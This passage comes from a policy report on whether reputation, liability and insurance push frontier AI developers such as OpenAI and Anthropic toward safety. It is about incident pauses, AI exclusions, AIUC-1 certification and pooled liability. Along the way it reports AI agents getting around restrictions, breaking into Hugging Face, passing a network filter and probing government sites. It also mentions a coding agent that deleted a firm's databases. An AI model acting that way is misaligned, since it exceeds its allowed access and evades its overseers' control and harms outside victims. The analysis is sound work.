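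The revenue figures are also uncertain. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearly $70 billion, up from the more than $40 billion reported in mid-August. OpenAI seemed to have grown very quickly in the two months after a serious accident. On October 8, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected the number to $50 billion. OpenAI had given investors a higher figure to make comparison with Anthropic easier. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's share as an expense. For some of these sales, OpenAI counts only what it receives. Both methods follow American accounting rules, but someone who didn't know the difference would have thought that OpenAI's revenue had grown by about 75% in six weeks, when the increase was closer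 to 25%.

The hardest problem is that nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have grown without the incident. Its revenue in the previous quarter was about $6.7 billion. If it would otherwise have grown by 60%, to $10.7 billion, then the incident cost it $700 million in three months, more than twice the cost of the $300 million safety practice in the earlier examples. A penalty that large would matter a great deal to OpenAI's decisions, but outsiders would see only that its revenue had grown by nearly 50%.

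Share prices are of limited help here because the two companies with the best-documented incidents weren't listed, and a small loss is hard to detect in a large company's share price. If, again with invented numbers, an incident cost a technology company worth $3 trillion about $6 billion in future profits, its shares should fall by 0.2%, well within an ordinary day's movement. The share prices of companies that depend heavily on OpenAI might be more informative. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% on December 4, after the Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's flat sales, though a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive had also unsettled investors. A researcher could look for a similar fall on July 21.

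### What the developers paused

OpenAI stopped some of its work almost immediately after the break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) says that it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer.

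By pausing, OpenAI mostly gave up some of its speed in the race described in earlier sections. It probably didn't lose immediate sales, because work on products for customers continued. OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

OpenAI delayed Astra too. On August 7 it announced that the model might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework, which calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the largest training run restarted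 on August 28, after the company put new security requirements in place. Astra's release began less than a week later.

A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI said it would stop nearly all activity, including training and testing, in which its most capable models could operate tools. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

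The shelved release may have cost OpenAI more than the break-ins did. OpenAI's sales stopped growing during the two months when it would have been selling the model. It released other models then, including a cheap one for routine work called GPT-6.1 Terra, and the published explanations for the slowdown focus on GPT-6.2. But a 20% shortfall is worth about $12 billion a year, so if even a tenth of it came from the missing model, OpenAI's caution cost it sales at a rate of more than $1 billion a year.

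Anthropic's pauses were narrower. It stopped its cybersecurity tests in July, and said in an August 31 post that it had also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These accounts include no pause of its main training runs or of a planned release.

### Why did they pause?

Customers and investors probably didn't cause the first pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic acted within days of learning what their models had done, before many customers could have left. In its August explanation, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident, Astra's abilities and rapid progress in its research, and didn't mention customers or investors. Companies don't always publish their real motives, but some of the new safeguards made Astra more annoying to use, which suggests OpenAI didn't add them to please customers. OpenAI warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, sometimes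 on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Customers may have had more influence on the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that gives an agent access to its files has good reason to want the agent to stay within its limits, so the fault would have made the model a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. OpenAI could have shelved it for purely commercial reasons.

Employees probably mattered more in September than in July. The Irish Times reports that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met after the Hugging Face disclosure, and that many agreed AI was developing too quickly. They may have pressed their managers privately. But Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8, after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, so the public protest that followed his resignation can't explain the summer pauses. The protest could have made the September pause easier to order. Shortly before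 that pause, Sam Altman told staff he was willing to slow down alongside rivals, and OpenAI then paused without waiting for them.

Governments had made few threats by August. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about Astra's delay. The company may still have hoped to avoid stricter rules, and the European Commission gained its power to fine developers in August. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations in September, so political pressure better explains OpenAI's later decisions than its first ones.

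The timing of all the pauses is consistent with concern about legal liability. Once OpenAI knew that its agents could escape and attack other companies, a second attack would have been much harder to defend in court. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they built models they knew could cause catastrophic harm. Neither company gave lawsuits as a reason for pausing, but companies are unlikely to disclose that concern publicly.

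The planned share sales could have made developers either more or less cautious. Investors wanted fast growth, which a long pause would threaten, but another accident just before a sale might have frightened them. A company preparing to sell shares also has a legal reason not to hide serious problems from buyers. This might help explain why Anthropic disclosed break-ins that two of the victims hadn't noticed. But it had already told its evaluation partner and at least two of the victims, so the break-ins might have become public anyway.

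The simplest explanation is probably that the leaders themselves were alarmed. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and Park, writing for the news site Forkast, notes that Altman was talking about pacing development on July 28, three weeks before OpenAI announced its pause. Anthropic stopped its tests the day it first saw signs of trouble, when nobody outside the company knew about them.

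But OpenAI didn't pause in May, when one of its teams first saw agents getting around their restrictions. By late July, senior people understood what the agents were doing, and Hugging Face had told the public about the attack. The published record fits two explanations for the pause. OpenAI may have acted because senior people understood the problem, in which case it might have paused even if the attack had stayed secret. Or it may have acted because of the publicity, which would mean that concern for its reputation did influence it, but only after an outside victim had made the problem visible.

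Alarm also has a limited effect when a company has to act alone. In February, Anthropic had dropped its earlier promise to pause training. Zvi interprets its October filing to mean that it will let in outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down more broadly only if the rest of the industry does too. He also points out that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

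## How do insurers make their customers safer, and what do they offer AI developers?

If an insurer had covered the damage when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it would have lost money whether or not OpenAI's customers cared about the incident. A liability policy pays for harm that the policyholder is legally responsible for, including harm to people who never bought anything from it. An insurer therefore has a financial interest in preventing harm to people whom customers and investors can mostly ignore. Insurers have used their influence over policyholders to make boilers, cars and buildings safer. In AI, they have so far put more effort into limiting what they cover than into reducing the risk, and the largest developers seem to hold very little insurance compared with the harm they could cause.

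### The insurer's tools

An insurer can charge risky policyholders a higher premium and lower it when they take precautions. It can also set a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything, so the policyholder still has some reason to avoid accidents.

Many policies come with conditions. A cyber insurer may require a company's staff to confirm their identity with a second device when they log in. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had allegedly overstated its use of this precaution before criminals attacked it.

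Some insurers inspect what they insure. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company was founded in 1866, when boilers often exploded, and sent engineers to examine its customers' boilers. An insurer can also refuse to cover a customer, which hurts most when the customer can't do business without insurance, as when a bank won't lend against an uninsured building.

Insurers sometimes pay for safety research too. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect people. Trout adds that insurers may lobby for stricter regulation of the people they insure, since fewer accidents mean fewer claims.

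### When insurance makes people less careful

Insurance also creates moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care that follows when someone else bears the loss. Trout, whose employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells insurance for AI, weighs this against the insurer's tools. If the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes, he calls the result a net regulatory effect. If they prevent less, it is a net hazard effect. (He says AIUC did not pay for the research.)

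Suppose a developer has a 4% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm for which it would be liable. A safety practice that costs $15 million a year would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $20 million a year.

| The developer's situation | What it saves by adopting the practice | Does it adopt? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, and able to pay the whole $1 billion | $20 million a year | Yes |
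| Fully insured, at a premium that ignores the practice | Nothing | No |
| Fully insured, at a premium that tracks its risk | $20 million a year | Yes |
| Uninsured, and able to pay only $500 million | $10 million a year | No |

For a developer that could pay for all the harm it causes, insurance at a flat premium removes the reason to be careful, and a premium that accurately reflects its risk only restores that reason. A deductible could help, but a safety practice that halves the annual chance of an accident from 4% to 2% saves the developer only 2% of the deductible each year. The deductible would have to be more than $750 million for the practice to be worth $15 million a year.

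Insurance can do more good with the developer that could pay only $500 million. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. If it were fully insured at a premium that tracked its risk, it would adopt the practice because doing so would save it $20 million.

But this company has little reason to buy the policy. Without insurance it can expect to lose $20 million a year. With insurance it would pay $20 million in premiums, plus $15 million for the practice. It would probably stay uninsured unless a customer, a lender or the law insisted on cover. (The next section discusses laws that would.)

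Insurers can also correct incentives when precautions benefit other people. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant. This also protects the neighbours, but the homeowner gains nothing from their safety and so spends too little on fire-resistance. An insurer that covered the whole street would save money on every house. Similarly, an insurer of several AI developers might pay for safety research that no single developer would fund, because its rivals could use the results for free.

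### The argument over regulation by insurance

The best-known case for relying on insurers is Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They compare an insurer to a regulator, because both have to work out how likely various harms are and which precautions are worth taking. They also compare an insurer to a court, because it has to verify what happened before it pays a claim. They argue that insurers sometimes do this work better than governments, partly because insurers collect more information about risk.

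Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz disagreed in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout cites them for cases in which insurers failed to control moral hazard, charged too little to win customers, or failed to coordinate with one another. Some insurers encouraged policyholders to hide information or go through box-ticking exercises to avoid liability.

Insurers' incentives help explain these failures. Most commercial policies last a year, so an insurer that spends $5 million learning how to make a developer safer may lose the developer to a cheaper rival at the next renewal, and the rival will benefit from the improvement. Raising the premium or excluding the risk is much easier.

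Trout notes that everyone agrees insurance sometimes makes people safer, but he thinks both sides of the debate have settled for collecting examples, so he tries to work out when it happens. He concludes that insurers can do little more to prevent product faults and small losses, because customers and liability law already give companies a reason to prevent them. They can help most with rare, severe accidents that hurt outsiders. If he is right, insurance could be most useful where pressure from customers and investors is weakest.

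But he doesn't expect insurers to achieve this in AI unless governments introduce a carefully designed requirement to buy insurance. Such a requirement could benefit companies like his employer, although his argument may still be correct.

### Did cyber insurers improve security?

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, because insurers had to price the risks of a fast-changing technology with few records of past losses. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, treat it as a warning in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

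For years, cyber insurers relied mostly on questionnaires that applicants filled in themselves. According to Semafor, insurers struggled to price cyber risks in the 2010s and suffered massive losses. In *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021), Jamie MacColl, Jason Nurse and James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had done less for security than policymakers might have hoped.

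By then, insurers were losing a lot of money to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They responded by raising prices, which more than doubled in the United States during 2021, according to the insurance broker Marsh. Many also refused to insure companies that lacked two-step logins or secure backups.

This is probably the best evidence that insurers can improve security, since some companies had to adopt these precautions to stay insured. However, the insurers acted only after heavy losses, and the precautions they required were fairly cheap and already familiar to security experts. It is hard to say how many attacks the requirements prevented, because companies had their own reasons to guard against ransomware. Premiums began to fall again in 2023 as insurers competed for business.

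Insurers also seem to have made security worse in one respect. When a client reports a breach, the insurer often sends the client to an approved law firm, which then hires the technical investigators. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in this work for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers sometimes told investigators not to recommend improvements, and tightly restricted who could see the findings, so that people suing the client couldn't use them in court. As a result, the client learned less about how to prevent the next attack, and the insurer learned less about what was causing its losses.

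This could easily happen in AI. Liability policies usually forbid policyholders from admitting fault without the insurer's consent, so an insurer that expected claims from the victims of the Hugging Face break-in might well have objected to METR and Redwood's published report on it.

An AI insurer would also have less experience to learn from than cyber insurers, which have thousands of clients and a steady supply of claims, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies the lack of data on the frequency and size of losses as the first problem to fix. It also recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems, so that insurers don't have to guess. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, AIUC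 proposed classifying incidents by what failed, who was harmed and which safeguard limited the loss. Such records would help insurers decide which safety practices deserve a lower premium.

### Exclusions and silent cover

Most American businesses of any size have a commercial general liability policy. It pays if they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as defaming a competitor in an advertisement. Many insurers write these policies using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk.

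ISO's first standard exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. Jergler (2026) gives Verisk's description of them in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

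These forms can apply to a great many claims. They define generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The harm only has to arise out of such a system for the exclusion to apply. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI only for one estimate. If that estimate contributed to an accident, the exclusion could apply to the claim.

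Some insurers have drafted broader exclusions of their own. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that WR Berkley proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even when a product merely contains the technology.

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched filings with state regulators up to the end of July 2026. It found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were already in force, across 49 states and the District of Columbia. The records covered several kinds of business insurance, mostly those that contractors and small firms buy.

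The number of filings in force doesn't show how many insurers use the exclusions, because a filing only gives an insurer permission to use one, and an insurer may file the same form in dozens of states. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, treats the number as evidence of rapid adoption and names Chubb, Travelers and AIG among the insurers that had filed. But AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In July, even a Verisk executive who had helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

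Insurers worry that one mistake could cause thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not the failure of a model that thousands of companies use.

Imagine an insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than about $130 million. If they all depend on the same model, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but in the second case one bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

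A policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI may still pay for harm involving it, which insurers call silent cover. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) mentions that employment insurance might cover discrimination by an AI hiring tool. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurance covers are covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

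Silent cover is probably the worst arrangement for safety, because the insurer bears the loss without having asked how the policyholder uses AI or charged more for careless use. An exclusion at least returns the loss to the company that could have prevented it. But it applies equally to careful and careless companies, so it gives them no reason to adopt any practice beyond what their own losses would justify.

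Marsh objects to the exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs its insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. Marsh said it would advise clients to find another insurer if theirs imposed an AI exclusion. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes Studer's argument that AI is often so mixed with older causes of loss that it is "impossible to unbundle". Marsh represents the buyers of insurance, so it wants them to have more coverage. But its chief executive, John Doyle, also pointed out that insurers had seen very few AI claims so far.

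### Specialist AI policies

Other insurers see an opportunity in covering AI. Munich Re offers a policy that pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Its subsidiary HSB, the modern name of the Hartford boiler insurer, began selling AI liability insurance to small businesses in March 2026. In one example HSB gives of what it would cover, a customer's home floods after a chatbot wrote the installation guide for an appliance.

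QBE, an Australian insurer, covers fines under the EU's AI Act if the policyholder can show that it complied with the act's governance rules. This makes safety a condition of cover, although a company that complied with the rules is less likely to be fined.

Many cyber insurers now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the software company PocketOS's databases and their backups in nine seconds. The agent used valid credentials and nobody had attacked the company, so a typical cyber policy might not have paid.

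Specialist policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that some cover only a model that the buyer declared in advance, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer can't explain. A policy limited to a declared model could be out of date within months, because developers replace their models so quickly, and a black-box exclusion might apply to every frontier model.

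### What AIUC-1 tests, and whom it binds

AIUC combines insurance with AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents that it launched in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. An outside auditor reviews the certified company's policies and evidence once a year, and AIUC tests the agent itself every quarter.

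The tests focus on what could go wrong for a business that uses the agent. According to Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited to perform the audits, AIUC-1 covers leaks of customer data, attempts to trick the agent into ignoring its safeguards, false answers, and use of tools without permission.

The society controls come closest to preventing catastrophes. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists two of them, under which a company is to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and against catastrophic misuse. Zeltser warns that paperwork alone can satisfy some controls in this area.

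AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard that binds whichever company seeks the certificate, usually the deployer rather than the developer of the underlying model. Fin, which makes a customer-service agent, and ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, both have certificates. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* describes the standard as relevant to organisations that develop or deploy agents, so a frontier developer could seek certification for agents it sells under its own name, though none appears to have done so.

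The certificate therefore has little direct effect on how developers train their models, how long they test them or when they release them. It may have an indirect effect, because certified companies have to vet their suppliers. If enough of them asked developers for the same evidence, developers might start producing it. But the deployer chooses which agent to certify and which of its tools to include, so it can leave out the riskiest ones.

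Zeltser is mainly concerned that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money, because they would have to pay for the accidents. How convincing this is depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear, rather than its backers at Lloyd's of London.

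### What frontier developers hold

Frontier developers buy much the same insurance as other large companies. An Anthropic job advertisement for someone to run its insurance programme lists directors' and officers', cyber, and property and casualty insurance, as well as cover for technology that fails to work as promised.

These policies are small next to the possible claims. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* repeats the figure. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, an apparent repost of the Financial Times article, also cites another person familiar with the policy who said the true amount was much lower. At OpenAI's latest rate of sales, $300 million is less than three days' revenue.

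Insurers who specialise in AI think the largest developers could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. They have an interest in making the danger sound large, but Anthropic gave investors a similar warning. According to CBS News, it wrote in its filing that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It also called the AI insurance market "nascent and evolving", according to the National Law Review, and said it might be unable to buy some kinds of cover at a reasonable price or at all.

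George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

In the meantime, developers can pay for losses themselves. OpenAI has considered setting aside some of its investors' money for this, and Anthropic used its own funds for part of its copyright settlement with authors. This self-insurance avoids moral hazard because the developer bears its own losses. But no outsider inspects the developer's work, and the developer has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay.

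Insurers can't put much pressure on a developer through price when they provide so little cover. Suppose OpenAI's insurers charge $15 million a year for $300 million of cover, or 5%. If they doubled the premium because OpenAI skipped the $300 million safety practice from the earlier examples, the extra premiums would take 20 years to add up to the cost of the practice. The insurers' own interest in safety is limited too, because they would lose the same $300 million whether an accident caused $400 million or $40 billion of damage.

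### Directors' insurance

Insurance for directors and officers may give insurers more influence because it protects the people who make the decisions. The investor David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, suggested that under the voluntary White House accord on AI, an insurer could in some circumstances use an employee's internal report of a safety issue to refuse to pay claims against the company's directors.

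A company usually pays its directors' legal costs, but when shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf, Delaware law generally doesn't let the company pay the settlement. Boeing's directors relied on their insurers to pay such a settlement after the 737 MAX crashes. A director who expected to pay personally would have a strong reason to read safety reports and act on them.

But the same threat could discourage people from writing the reports. If directors can lose their insurance over a written warning, managers may prefer to hear about problems in conversation, much as lawyers kept investigators' findings out of writing after cyberattacks. Many directors' policies already protect a director who didn't know about a colleague's wrongdoing, and because insurers compete for this business, a developer could look for a policy that also covered ignored warnings. Sacks was describing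 what insurers might do, and no insurer is known to have denied cover to a frontier developer's directors on these grounds.

### Has an insurer changed a developer's practice?

No insurer is publicly known to have made a frontier developer delay a model, test it more thoroughly or adopt any other safety practice. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't mention insurers when they explained why they paused some of their work in 2026. The clearest examples of insurers influencing AI safety involve companies that use or sell agents, such as those seeking AIUC-1 certificates.

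Some of insurers' influence may have gone unreported, because insurance contracts are usually private. Insurers often run simulations to estimate how often an AI system makes mistakes before they agree to cover it. A developer might quietly fix a fault that an insurer found this way.

Developers may also want a policy to reassure regulators and investors. According to the Wall Street Journal, insurers sell specialist policies to the major AI companies partly for this purpose, since even a small policy shows that an outsider examined the risk and accepted some of it. This could give an insurer more influence than its $50 million limit suggests, provided that it sometimes refuses to insure developers.

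## Can reputation and insurance put a price on an AI catastrophe?

An AI catastrophe could cost many thousands of times the $50 million that Munich Re's policy for AI errors will pay. Bigger policies would be of limited help, because a developer has little reason to insure against the part of the harm that exceeds everything it owns, since that part would fall on its victims.

### A company can't lose more than it has

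The standard analysis is Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it would cost $30,000, because a court can't collect any more. More generally, if a company with assets A has a chance p each year of causing harm H for which it is liable, it acts as if its expected loss were

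p × min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $2 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer expects to lose only $2 billion because it can't lose more than it is worth. A safety practice that costs $3 billion a year would halve the risk. This would reduce the expected harm to society by $5 billion a year, which is more than the practice costs, but it would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $1 billion, so the developer declines.

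Anthropic was worth roughly two trillion dollars in early December 2026. Most of that value is future profits that investors expect. Shareholders would lose it in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to be careful, but victims couldn't collect profits the company never earned. They would have a better chance of collecting its cash.

The developer in the previous section's example also has little reason to insure fully, because four-fifths of the premium would pay for harm that its victims would otherwise bear. Shavell showed that a company in this position would buy no insurance if it cared only about its average returns.

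Partial insurance hardly changes the decision. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover in total. The table assumes that premiums equal expected claims and fall when the developer becomes safer.

| The developer's situation | What it saves each year by adopting the $3 billion practice |
|---|---|
| Able to pay all $10 trillion | $5 billion |
| Able to pay $2 trillion, uninsured | $1 billion |
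| The same, with a $50 million policy | $1 billion plus $25,000 |
| The same, with a $20 billion policy | $1.01 billion |
| The same, uninsured, with a 50% chance that the government would rescue its shareholders | $500 million |

These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. A negligence rule gives a company a stronger incentive because it owes nothing if it took reasonable care. If courts counted the $3 billion practice as reasonable care, adopting it would remove the developer's whole $2 billion expected loss instead of half of it. The practice would still cost more than it saved, but a developer worth more than $3 trillion would adopt it, whereas under strict liability the developer would have to be worth more than $6 trillion. Courts would first have to know which practices were reasonable, which is difficult when even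 the developers disagree.

### Why insurers struggle to charge for the risk

Insurers usually base premiums on past claims, but there has been no AI catastrophe. After five years without one, the annual chance could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even after 30 years, it could still be nearly 10%. An insurer offering $1 billion of cover would need to charge about $1 million a year if the annual chance were 0.1% and about $100 million if it were 10%.

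Smaller past incidents are a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. Misinformation dominated the incidents, and the lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. Insurers can learn very little about the chance that an agent will shut down a power grid from a long record of chatbots inventing facts.

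Losses may also hit many policyholders at once, as in the earlier example of 10,000 policies that depend on one model. RAND identified five ways AI losses could accumulate across different kinds of insurance. Kevin Kalinich of Aon warned American lawmakers in July 2025 of "unquantifiable aggregate exposures", according to Browne Jacobson's *Aon Calls For National AI Regulation Framework* (2025). A catastrophe could also reduce the value of the shares and bonds that insurers would have to sell to pay claims.

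There isn't enough insurance money in any case. Trout puts the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, the capital they hold beyond their expected liabilities, at around $1.1 trillion, and they need it for hurricanes and everything else. Even a much smaller disaster would exceed the $20 billion limit. In a report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage, and cost the economy trillions if insurers, customers and investors then withdrew from AI (PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026)). Some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and help to sell AI insurance.

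Capital is expensive even when insurers can find it. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting $20 billion at risk, they would need $1 billion a year. With a 0.1% annual chance of losing the money, expected claims would be only $20 million a year. An insurer can reduce this cost by using the same capital to back unrelated risks, but a developer might still have to pay many times its expected claims.

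Victims would also have to prove what caused the harm. If terrorists had consulted three chatbots and a textbook, it could be very hard to show that the attack depended on any one model, particularly if its developer had deleted the conversations under a zero-retention contract. If victims had a one-in-four chance of winning, the safety practice would save the uninsured developer in the example only $250 million a year. American courts often refuse to compensate businesses that lost income but suffered no physical damage, so a developer might owe nothing for much of the economic loss.

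Even if a victim has a strong case, the developer's insurer might have a reason not to pay. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. The drug company Merck's insurers argued that a war exclusion applied to its claim of about $1.4 billion over NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that Western governments blamed on Russia. An appeals court in New Jersey sided with Merck in 2023, almost six years after the attack.

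A developer may also expect the government to step in. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan's government kept the plant's owner, Tepco, in business with public money and took control of it. PJ Media's *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident" Is 'Inevitable'* (2026), a commentary on a conservative site, argues that investors have put so much into AI infrastructure that halting development would endanger the world economy. Developers who believe this may reasonably expect a rescue, which would protect their shareholders from part of the loss.

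An insurer could profitably sell cover against human extinction at any price, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Bloomberg Law makes a similar point about harm "on a civilizational scale", but adds that most AI events could be severe without reaching that scale. Trout thinks insurers could still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly, because many precautions against survivable disasters should also help prevent unsurvivable ones. This seems plausible for better security, but less so when the threat is a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control.

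### Why a good name doesn't fill the gap

A good reputation is weak protection against a rare accident, because careful and careless developers have much the same record until one happens. If one developer has a 0.1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe and another has half that chance, then after ten years the riskier one has a 99% chance of a clean record and the safer one has a 99.5% chance.

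After a catastrophe, customers would know which developer to avoid, but that developer would probably be bankrupt. The $2 trillion already includes the value of its reputation, because investors pay more for a company whose customers trust it. Adding lost reputation to the developer's other losses would therefore count the same money twice.

Near misses could reveal carelessness earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic both had alarming ones in 2026, though there was little sign that customers punished either company for them.

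One developer's accident could also damage its rivals, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged the whole nuclear industry. AI companies seem to worry about this. PJ Media, citing Axios, describes several of them preparing together for a serious incident that might lead the public and Congress to press the government to shut them down.

When developers share a reputation, each has less reason to protect it. Suppose five developers are worth $1 trillion each, and a serious accident by any of them would reduce the value of all five by 40%. The industry would lose $2 trillion, but the developer that caused the accident would lose only $400 billion. If it prevented the accident, its four rivals would also benefit without having paid for the precautions.

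Companies sometimes respond to this problem by policing one another. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and compares their performance. The mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants uses the institute's assessments to set premiums. This is an encouraging precedent, but most of the utilities were local monopolies, so they didn't lose customers by helping another plant. They also had a federal regulator that could close a dangerous plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, and antitrust law makes them nervous about agreeing to slow down.

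### How other industries insure disasters

Insurers cover some events that are rare, enormous and hard to predict. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, there was hardly any record of accidents at nuclear power plants. American insurers still pooled $60 million of liability cover for each reactor site, and the government promised another $500 million.

Today the act has two tiers of private money. The operator of each large reactor site must first buy $500 million of liability insurance from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the two tiers come to roughly $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress would decide whether to compensate victims further.

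This gives the operators some reason to care about one another's safety, but it doesn't price the worst accidents. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of Fukushima at about $190 billion, nearly 12 times what the American system could pay. The limit on liability was deliberate, because companies had been unwilling to build reactors without one.

Benjamin Gil Friedman has proposed "shared residual liability" for frontier AI companies. As a rough illustration, suppose five developers each had to contribute $100 billion after a catastrophe at any one of them. They would raise $500 billion, far more than the nuclear operators would but only 5% of the $10 trillion in the example. If each company had a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe, each developer would expect to lose $100 million a year because of each rival. A developer might pay for some inspectors to reduce that loss, but it wouldn't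 fund a rival's $3 billion safety practice.

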